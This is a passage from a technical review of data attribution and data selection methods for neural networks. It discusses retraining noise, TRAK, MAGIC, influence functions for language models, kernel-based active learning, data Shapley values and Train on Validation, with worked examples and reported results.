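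### Noise in the target

Retraining is also a noisy yardstick, because cold starts with different random seeds differ and no method can predict that difference from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ of a retrained output $f$ as

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f),$$

where the average runs over seeds. A better method can shrink only the squared term. The variance stays the same whatever the method.

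This limits the score that even a perfect method can get. Suppose that the average outputs of networks trained on different datasets have standard deviation $s$, and that outputs from different seeds on the same dataset have standard deviation $\sigma$. If the researchers average $m$ runs per dataset, a perfect prediction of the average output has an expected correlation of about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2/m}}$$

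with their measurements. With $\sigma=s$, that is 0.71 for one run per dataset and 0.91 for five.

Removing a single example from a large dataset changes the output very little, so $s$ is small and the limit can be severe. A common alternative is to retrain on many random subsets of the data, which differ from each other in thousands of examples. The linear datamodeling score uses this approach. For a chosen test example, the method being tested assigns a score to every training example, then predicts the output of a network trained on a subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the outputs of networks actually trained on the subsets, averaged over test examples.

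The two kinds of test can give very different impressions of the same method. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, evaluated an influence estimate on a fully connected network with 110,000 weights trained on MNIST. Its linear datamodeling score was 0.49, but its correlation with the effect of removing single examples was only 0.022. Both figures matched or exceeded those of the best existing methods. Noise between seeds could explain the low correlation. If that noise were 45 times as large as the spread of the true effects, even a perfect prediction would score 0.022 with one run per removal. The estimates could also be poor for single examples. It is unclear which explanation is right, and therefore how well any of these methods predicts the effect of removing one example.

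The linear datamodeling score also has limitations. It is a rank correlation, so it doesn't penalise a method that overstates every change a hundredfold. It adds up the scores of individual examples, which ignores overlap between them, whereas the block update handles overlap exactly for a linearised network. Its subsets come from data that the network could have trained on, typically with the same mix of sources, but data that a team adds later may be different.

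### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score and a method based on the empirical NTK at the trained weights. For a classifier, the method uses the output $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss $-\log p$ then equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the loss of a two-class logistic regression. Linearising $f$ around the trained weights turns a network with any number of classes into one logistic regression whose features are the gradients of $f$.

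Those gradients have millions of entries, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix that reduces them to $k$ numbers while roughly preserving their inner products. With $\phi_i$ for the reduced gradient of example $i$ and $\Phi$ for the matrix of all of them, the score of training example $i$ for a test example $z$ is

$$\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

The factor $1-p_i$ serves as the residual. With a ridge, the rest of the expression is entry $i$ of $\Theta(z,X)(K+\beta I)^{-1}$, which is the weight that kernel regression gives to training example $i$. The random reduction appears to do limited harm. Engel and colleagues reduced gradients to 10,240 numbers for a ResNet-18 and a BERT model and found that large errors in the similarity between two examples were exponentially rare.

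The exact Newton step for logistic regression divides by one minus the leverage. Park and colleagues left out this denominator because it had little effect on their results. The effect may have been small because they reduced the gradients to $k$ features. The leverages in a regression on $k$ features add up to $k$, so with 5,000 features and 50,000 examples, for example, the average leverage is 0.1. Leaving out the denominator could matter much more in the full gradient space of a large network, where leverages can be close to 1.

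Park and colleagues repeat the calculation for several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results, which smooths out differences between seeds. They also shrink small scores to zero, choosing the threshold that gives the best linear datamodeling score on networks they have already trained, so the method needs some retraining before it can be used.

The evaluation of TRAK used 100 random halves of each training set, with five networks trained on each half and their outputs averaged. The tasks were image classification with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and question answering with BERT. TRAK scored much higher than influence functions and methods that only compare gradients. It scored comparably to datamodels, which are fitted directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained networks, and used less than a hundredth of their computation on average.

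This is the best evidence that an empirical NTK at trained weights can help predict the results of retraining from scratch, even after large changes to the data. It covers only averages over seeds and the ranking of changes, so it doesn't show that the kernel can predict the size of a change in one particular network.

### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the random variation between training runs by keeping the initial weights and the order of the training batches the same, so a network's output depends only on the data. They then predict how that particular network would have turned out with different data, and a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

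Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, keeps the idea of an influence function but computes the derivative exactly. It gives each training example a weight in the loss and differentiates the final output with respect to all of those weights, through every step of the training run. Working backwards from the end of training, it restores the optimiser's state at each step, calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the step, and passes the sensitivity of the final output back to the previous step. Storing every state would take too much memory, so it recomputes many of them. Ilyas and Engstrom report that, for each test example, this takes three to five times as much computation as training the network.

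The scores are linear datamodeling scores for networks retrained without a random 1% of the data. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, while the best existing methods scored 0.25. The comparison included TRAK and EK-FAC, which approximates the matrix of second derivatives layer by layer. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the losses themselves, not just their order. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

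MAGIC and the older methods all extrapolate linearly from the full dataset. MAGIC's predictions are nearly perfect when 1% of the data is removed, so the network's response to that removal must be nearly linear, and the older methods must be less accurate because their slope is wrong. They calculate the slope from the final weights and treat the gradients as fixed, although the weights changed throughout training.

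However, the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 is only an upper limit on the accuracy lost by fixing the kernel, because TRAK has other sources of error. It is designed to predict the average over seeds, while this test uses one seed. It also randomly projects the gradients to fewer dimensions and ignores leverage. A linearised retraining prediction with the full kernel and the exact block update might do better than 0.25, but nobody has reported that comparison on these networks.

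MAGIC has the same weakness at high leverage as other influence functions. For the example with residual 0.1 and leverage 0.8, it would also give −0.08, because it extrapolates linearly from an exact derivative while the true response is curved. Its score fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, which they attribute to curvature. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the data's weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, which fits Fort and colleagues' finding that the first few epochs determine where a network ends up. However, the method then can't account for the data seen during those steps.

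For one or two test inputs, MAGIC is more accurate than the kernel approximation and takes a manageable amount of compute. It needs one backward pass through training for each test input, whereas a single kernel matrix works for all of them. Look-ahead acquisition, which scores each candidate by its effect on thousands of other inputs, would therefore take a lot of compute with MAGIC.

### Language models

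The linear datamodeling score requires hundreds of retrained networks, which Jiao, Pan and colleagues (*DATE-LM*, 2025) consider infeasible for all but the smaller language models. Most evidence on larger models is therefore indirect.

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, compress training gradients so that engineers can store them and reuse them for many questions. Retraining was feasible for GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, and their method predicted the retrained models better with 96 kilobytes per example than rival compression methods did with 1,536 kilobytes. An uncompressed gradient takes 162 megabytes.

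Heo and colleagues couldn't retrain models of 1 to 32 billion weights, so they measured how well the compressed scores agreed with EK-FAC's. They justify this with the GPT-2 results, where settings that agreed more with EK-FAC also had higher linear datamodeling scores, with a rank correlation of 0.84 or 0.95 depending on how they measured agreement. This supports the ranking of compression methods, but it doesn't show whether EK-FAC itself predicts retraining at 32 billion weights, because EK-FAC was the reference there.

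Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the matrix of second derivatives by sampling many weight settings near the trained ones and measuring how the losses on a training example and a test example vary together. To leading order, this gives the ordinary influence function with a ridge. The higher-order terms include curvature that a linearised network lacks. They report that their method matches the best influence-function approximations in retraining experiments.

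Other researchers avoid retraining by testing methods on facts whose source they know. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and checked whether each method could find the documents that taught a given fact. When a single document stated each fact, TRAK found it about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, while EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that resembled the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the correct documents.

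This is not quite a retraining test. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one should barely change the model, so a correct prediction for any single removal would be close to zero. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the failure to averaging over the whole text, which dilutes the evidence contained in a few words of each document.

One of their remedies is relevant to the linearised formula. Cross-entropy multiplies each gradient by $1-p$, so words that the model already predicts confidently contribute almost nothing. Dropping that factor, and keeping only the highest-scoring words in each document, raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. In a real retraining test on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, dropping the factor alone improved the results of TRAK, EK-FAC and a simple gradient comparison by up to 4.9 times.

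The formula for a new example should include the residual $1-p$, because an example that the network already fits has no effect on retraining. If the network has already trained on an example, the residual may be small only because of that training, and the exact removal formula corrects for this by dividing by $1-h$. Methods that keep the residual but omit the denominator underestimate the effect of such examples, which may be part of the reason that dropping $1-p$ helps.

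## Evidence from choosing and valuing data

Comparing predictions with retrained networks takes many training runs, so several groups have instead tested the kernel by using it to choose data. They use its predictions to decide which examples to label, keep or discard, then measure the accuracy of a model trained on the resulting data. One of these studies also compares the kernel's predictions with the results of actual fine-tuning.

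### Scoring a candidate by its predicted effect

Look-ahead acquisition needs a rule to score each candidate from the predicted outputs. An older rule, expected error reduction, picks the candidate that would leave the model least uncertain about the unlabelled pool. But much of that uncertainty comes from inputs that are ambiguous whatever the training data. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore score how much the outputs change, hoping that the uncertainty from ambiguous inputs roughly cancels. Rules of this kind did better in their early trials.

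Their rule, most likely model output change, gives a candidate $x'$ the label that the current network favours. It then predicts the retrained network $f^+$ with the linearised formula, and adds up the changes over the unlabelled pool $U$:

$$A(x')=\sum_{x\in U}\big\|f(x)-f^+(x)\big\|_2 ,$$

where the norm runs over the classes. Using only the favoured label, instead of averaging over all of them, did not lower accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues suspect that this label is more trustworthy than the network's probabilities, especially after training with the squared loss.

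The update formula shows what this score rewards. If the network fits its old data and all classes share one kernel, the predicted change at $x$ is a single number times the candidate's residual vector $r'$, so

$$A(x')=\|r'\|\cdot\frac1u\sum_{x\in U}\big|\Theta(x,x')-\Theta(x,X)v\big| .$$

The length of $r'$ measures how far the network is from a confident answer on the candidate. The sum divided by $u$, the only part that depends on the kernel, measures how far a correction on the candidate would spread through the pool.

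For example, if the outputs for three classes are $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$, the rule uses the first class as the label, and the residual $(0.4,-0.3,-0.1)$ has length 0.51. With outputs of $(0.95,0.03,0.02)$ the length is 0.06, so the second candidate needs about eight times the spread to get the same score. The rule therefore includes a form of uncertainty sampling, which would favour the less confident candidates even without a kernel.

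The assumed label is also wrong most often for uncertain candidates. If the true class in the example is the second one, the residual is $(-0.6,0.7,-0.1)$, with length 0.93. Retraining on the true label would then change the outputs nearly twice as much as predicted, and in a different direction, even if the linear approximation were perfect.

### Results on four image collections

Mohamadi and colleagues started with a small labelled set and added images in cycles, retraining the network after each cycle. They tested ResNet-18 and wide residual networks, mostly with six random seeds per comparison.

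| Data | Labelled images at the start | Candidates per cycle | Images added per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 4,000 | 20 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |

The baselines included random choice, two measures of the current network's uncertainty (entropy and the gap between its two highest scores), and BADGE, which favours images whose last-layer gradients are large and varied. On SVHN, the kernel method beat all of them throughout training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it roughly matched or beat the best baseline. In some other combinations of network and dataset, it only matched entropy, which takes much less computation.

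A comparison on MNIST gives better evidence about the kernel, because it keeps the scoring rule and changes the method for predicting the retrained network. Mohamadi and colleagues replaced the empirical NTK with the infinite-width NTK, with a single gradient step on the candidate, and with a Gaussian process that uses the infinite-width kernel in place of the network. Only the empirical NTK beat random choice. The uncertainty part of the score can't explain the whole gain, because poor predictions of the retrained network were enough to remove it.

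Because the kernel can incorporate a new label without retraining, Mohamadi and colleagues also tried revealing the true label after each choice. On MNIST this version passed 94% accuracy within one cycle and reached 96% by the third, with about 160 labels. When the labels arrived only at the end of each cycle, accuracy levelled off at about 96%.

The gain may come from the true labels correcting wrong guesses or from the updates preventing redundant choices. Once the kernel contains an image and its label, the predicted output on a near-duplicate is already close to that label, so the near-duplicate's residual and score fall. Batch selection ignores this overlap and sends both copies to the annotators. Avoiding duplicates only requires the kernel to detect them, which is easier than predicting a retrained network's outputs.

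### Why the kernel beat real retraining

On MNIST the kernel method was over 100 times faster than look-ahead by actual retraining, and also more accurate. The higher accuracy is surprising, since the kernel is supposed to approximate that retraining. Mohamadi and colleagues explain that training a network to convergence for every candidate is hard. They retrained for 15 epochs, and suggest that a proper look-ahead would average several runs with different settings.

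The explanation is plausible, because one new image among 100 has a small effect and each retraining run adds its own random variation. Suppose two candidates would raise an output by 0.02 and 0.01, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.1. One run per candidate would then rank them correctly only 53% of the time. Adding up the changes over the pool averages out only some of this noise, because the randomness in a run can shift many outputs together. The closed form avoids this noise by using the same gradients for every candidate.

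In text classification, *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) placed each of 50 training examples in five different datasets and calculated its leave-one-out score in each. This score is the change in test accuracy from removing that example alone. With 500 training examples, at least one of the five scores differed in sign from the majority for between 86% and 98% of the examples, depending on the task. If the signs were random, this would happen 94% of the time. It was thus almost impossible to determine a single example's effect on accuracy from one measurement. However, some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the example's effect, because the other examples in the dataset also changed.

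Mohamadi and colleagues didn't test their explanation by training for longer or by averaging several runs per candidate. They judged the method only by accuracy and running time, and didn't compare the predicted outputs with those of the retrained networks, although the MNIST experiment produced 4,000 retrained networks in every cycle.

The accuracy gap shows that the kernel did not reproduce the outputs of the networks trained for 15 epochs, because otherwise both methods would have chosen the same images. Either the kernel predicted the result of full retraining better than those short runs did, or it chose good images for reasons that don't depend on accurate predictions.

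### How little accuracy a useful ranking needs

Choosing data is a much easier task than predicting outputs. Suppose that the benefit of labelling an image and the score used to rank it are both normally distributed, and that we label the 1,000 highest-scoring of 6,000 images. If the scores predict the benefit perfectly, the chosen images' average benefit is 1.5 standard deviations above the pool's. If the correlation between score and benefit is only 0.3, the average is still 0.45 standard deviations above the pool's. That is clearly better than random choice, even though the scores account for just 9% of the variation in benefit between images.

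A prediction can also be accurate without being useful. Training on a blurred or mislabelled photograph may change the network's outputs a great deal, exactly as predicted, and make the network worse.

If the method worked because its predictions were accurate, it should work better in wider networks, where the linear approximation is more accurate. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the width of a wide residual network on MNIST, and the method beat random choice at every width until accuracy levelled off. They conclude that the approximation is good enough for active learning, which is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the predictions for the narrow networks were accurate.

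Hemachandra, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees*, found that widening the network used for selection had a negligible effect on the accuracy of the final model. Their method uses the tangent kernel without predicting any retrained outputs. For each pool input $x$ they calculate

$$\sigma^2(x)=\Theta(x,x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x),$$

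the part of the input's gradient that the labelled examples don't cover. This is the quantity $u$ from the update formula, evaluated at $x$. For infinitely wide networks, they prove that the error at $x$ is, with high probability, at most a constant times $\sigma(x)$, provided that the kernel can represent the true function. They then add whichever candidate lowers the average of $\sigma^2$ over the pool the most. Labelling $x'$ lowers it at $x$ by

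$$\frac{\big(\Theta(x,x')-\Theta(x,X)v\big)^2}{u}.$$

The expression in brackets also appears in the linearised retraining prediction, but here no label or residual multiplies it.

In tests with few labels, this criterion generally chose better data than the output-change rule of Mohamadi and colleagues, and it lost little accuracy when the batches grew. With the total number of labels fixed, accuracy under the output-change rule fell sharply with larger batches on both datasets tested. Hemachandra and colleagues attribute this to less frequent labelling and less varied batches. They had to modify the rule for a setting its designers did not intend, with little training between batches, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better in ordinary use. It does show that the kernel can help to choose data without predicting any outputs, by measuring which gradients the labelled examples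 already cover.

### Data Shapley values from one kernel matrix

Data Shapley applies an idea from game theory to training examples. It takes the examples in a random order, adds them to the training set one by one, and records how much the performance improves when each one joins. The value of an example is its average improvement over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac1{n!}\sum_\pi\Big[U\big(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\}\big)-U\big(P_i^\pi\big)\Big],$$

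where $U(S)$ is the performance, usually the test accuracy, of a model trained on the set $S$, and $P_i^\pi$ is the set of examples that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

Suppose a dataset contains only two identical examples, and accuracy is 50% with neither and 80% with one or both. Removing either one leaves accuracy at 80%, so both have a leave-one-out score of zero. Data Shapley averages each example's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. The first one added contributes 30 points and the second contributes none, so each has a value of 15 points.

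Exact values require a trained model for every subset of the data. Researchers therefore sample random orders, but with 500 examples a single order still takes 500 fine-tuning runs. Wang and colleagues replace these runs with kernel regression in a method called FreeShap. They compute the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights once, for the whole dataset, and take out the rows and columns for each subset $S$:

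$$f_S(x)=\Theta(x,X_S)\,\Theta(X_S,X_S)^{-1}\,Y_S .$$

The formula omits the pretrained network's output. This omission matters most for small subsets, where the network's predictions still depend heavily on pretraining. Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and the pretrained network outputs $0.6$ on a test input and $-0.5$ on a training example labelled $-1$. The example has kernel value 2 with itself and 1 with the test input. The full formula predicts $0.6+\tfrac12(-1+0.5)=0.35$ after training on the example, so the test input stays positive. The shortened formula gives $\tfrac12\cdot(-1)=-0.5$, which puts the test input in the other class and changes the measured accuracy.

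Wang and colleagues checked FreeShap's values against Shapley values from real fine-tuning. For four text tasks, they drew 500 training examples, fine-tuned BERT on growing subsets of them, and compared the two methods' values for 50 examples. They also tested real training limited to one epoch per run, which takes less compute. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures only how well their order agrees.

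| Task | FreeShap, Pearson | FreeShap, Spearman | One epoch, Pearson | One epoch, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| MR (film reviews) | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

On every task, kernel regression matched full fine-tuning more closely than one epoch of real training did. A linear fit to FreeShap's values would explain 32% to 71% of the variation in the fine-tuned values. The fine-tuned values are estimates from sampled orderings, so even a perfect method would not reach a correlation of 1. These results are evidence that the kernel reflects fine-tuning, but as in the TRAK experiments, the comparison is between averages over many training sets, so errors on individual subsets can cancel out.

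Wang and colleagues then used the values to remove and select data, and they describe retraining the model each time. In the removal test, they took away 10% of the examples at a time. Accuracy generally fell faster when they started with FreeShap's highest-valued examples than when they started with the highest-valued examples from influence functions or two other attribution methods. Removing the lowest-valued examples did less damage and raised accuracy on three of the four tasks.

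The selection results are weaker. The table gives the improvement, in percentage points, from training on only the highest-valued examples, compared with BERT without fine-tuning on MR.

| Share of the data used | FreeShap | Random choice | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.5 | 19.7 | 13.7 | 2.7 |
| 4% | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.0 | 6.5 |
| 6% | 21.5 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| 8% | 21.7 | 20.2 | 15.5 | 6.5 |
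| 10% | 22.2 | 15.3 | 19.7 | 7.5 |

FreeShap beat influence functions and TracIn, which estimates how much each training example reduced the loss, but random choice usually beat those two methods as well. FreeShap led random choice by at most 1.6 points until the last row, where random choice fell by 5 points despite the larger training set, a drop that suggests a noisy measurement.

Wang and colleagues also tested FreeShap on finding wrong labels. They flipped 10% of the labels and inspected the examples from the lowest value upwards, which uncovered the errors faster than the rival methods did in seven of eight experiments. However, this task doesn't require predicting the effect of retraining, because an example whose label disagrees with those of its neighbours in the kernel will get a low value anyway.

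### Matching predictions, different values

FreeShap solves a system of equations for every subset, and the systems grow with the data. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* reduces this work by keeping only the kernel matrix's leading eigenvectors. If 50 eigenvectors stand in for 5,000 examples, no system has more than 50 unknowns. For BERT on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the method cut the calculation from 8 hours to 22 minutes. The data it chose was about as good, giving an average accuracy of 46.6%, compared with 46.8% for FreeShap.

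The speedup varies widely. With Llama-2 on a set of paired questions, the best speedup at similar accuracy was 1.4, and keeping 30% of the eigenvectors made the calculation about six times slower than FreeShap. Both methods stop going through an ordering of the data once accuracy is close to its value on the full dataset, and FreeShap stopped very early in the Llama-2 experiment. The timings exclude computing the kernel matrix, which both methods need.

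The paper's main theoretical result is that two kernels can give identical predictions after training on the full dataset and still give different Shapley values. A case with two training examples shows why. Both have label 1, and both have kernel value 1 with a test input whose label is also 1. Compare two possible kernel matrices for the training examples:

$$K_A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

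Both kernels predict $\tfrac23$ at the test input after training on both examples. With only one training example, $K_A$ predicts $\tfrac12$ whichever example is used, while $K_B$ predicts $\tfrac12$ after training on one and $\tfrac16$ after training on the other. If performance is minus the squared error, each example has a Shapley value of 0.444 under $K_A$, while the values under $K_B$ are 0.667 and 0.222. The values differ because they depend on the predictions from every subset, and kernels that agree on the full dataset can disagree on smaller subsets.

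The general proof gradually changes the kernel matrix in a direction that keeps the full-data predictions the same. If the Shapley values change at a non-zero rate along this path, then no bound on the difference between predictions can bound the difference between values. The paper assumes that such a direction exists, and constructs a case where a common approximation based on randomly chosen columns of the kernel matrix fails in this way. However, a small error in the whole kernel matrix guarantees a small error in the values, as long as the ridge grows in proportion to the size of the subset.

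The theorem compares kernels with one another, but the same reasoning applies to comparing a kernel with a real network. Most of the evidence that kernel regression comes close to fine-tuning is about accuracy after training on a complete dataset. Even if the kernel and the network agreed exactly after training on all the data, they could still assign different values to individual examples.

The paper tests data selection and removal by fitting the kernel formula to the remaining examples and reporting the accuracy of the resulting kernel model. It doesn't fine-tune a network in these tests, so the results would look just as good if the kernel predicted fine-tuning poorly. The tests also show that faithful data values aren't always the most useful. On CIFAR-10, data chosen with the full kernel gave an average accuracy of 72.6%, while data chosen with only 1% of the eigenvectors gave 77.0%,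 even though the final regression used the full kernel in both cases.

### Scoring examples with a little real training

Another way to score a large pool is to train the network briefly and watch what happens. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, start from the symmetry of the kernel. If $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta_x$ the weights after one gradient step on a training example $x$, the loss on a validation example $z$ falls by

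$$\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta_x,z)\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta,x).$$

The right-hand side is symmetric in $x$ and $z$, so to first order, training on $x$ helps with $z$ as much as training on $z$ helps with $x$. The researchers therefore train on the validation set and measure the effect on every pool example, instead of training on each pool example and measuring the effect on the validation set.

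The pool had 36,864 examples, and the validation set had 1,024 examples of the kind the model was meant to handle. Jain and colleagues trained the model for an epoch on 4,096 random pool examples, then for one more epoch on the validation set at a tenth of the learning rate. They scored each remaining pool example based on how much its loss changed during the validation epoch. They repeated this over four epochs and averaged the scores. Half of the final training set came from the highest-scoring examples and half from the random examples. Unlike look-ahead acquisition, the method needs labels for the whole pool, so it can choose training data but can't reduce the amount of labeling.

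They then fine-tuned real models on the chosen data. With Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and five mixtures of instruction datasets, choosing examples by their scores gave a lower test loss than choosing at random or choosing the most uncertain examples. In some cases the gain was as large as from doubling the number of examples. Their method also beat LESS, which compares compressed gradients of training and validation examples, on four of the five mixtures. On a task of recognising personal names, it improved on random choice but LESS did not.

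For a linearised network with the squared loss, Jain and colleagues prove that a close variant of their score tends, after many epochs, to a multiple of

$$r'\sum_z r_z\big(\Theta(z,x')-\Theta(z,X)v\big),$$

where $z$ runs over the validation examples, $r_z$ are their residuals, and $X$ holds the random examples used for training. The bracket is again the overlap from the update formula. An example scores highly if training on it would move the validation outputs towards their labels, whereas the rule of Mohamadi and colleagues rewards movement in any direction. The division by $u$ is missing, because the score measures how quickly the outputs start to respond to a new example and not where they end up.

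The brief training run may have done better than LESS because it uses the network's gradients as they change, whereas LESS relies on stored gradients. LESS also compresses its gradients, which could account for part of the difference. Jain and colleagues didn't include kernel regression among their baselines, so it is unknown whether a linearised retraining prediction would have chosen better data from the same pool.
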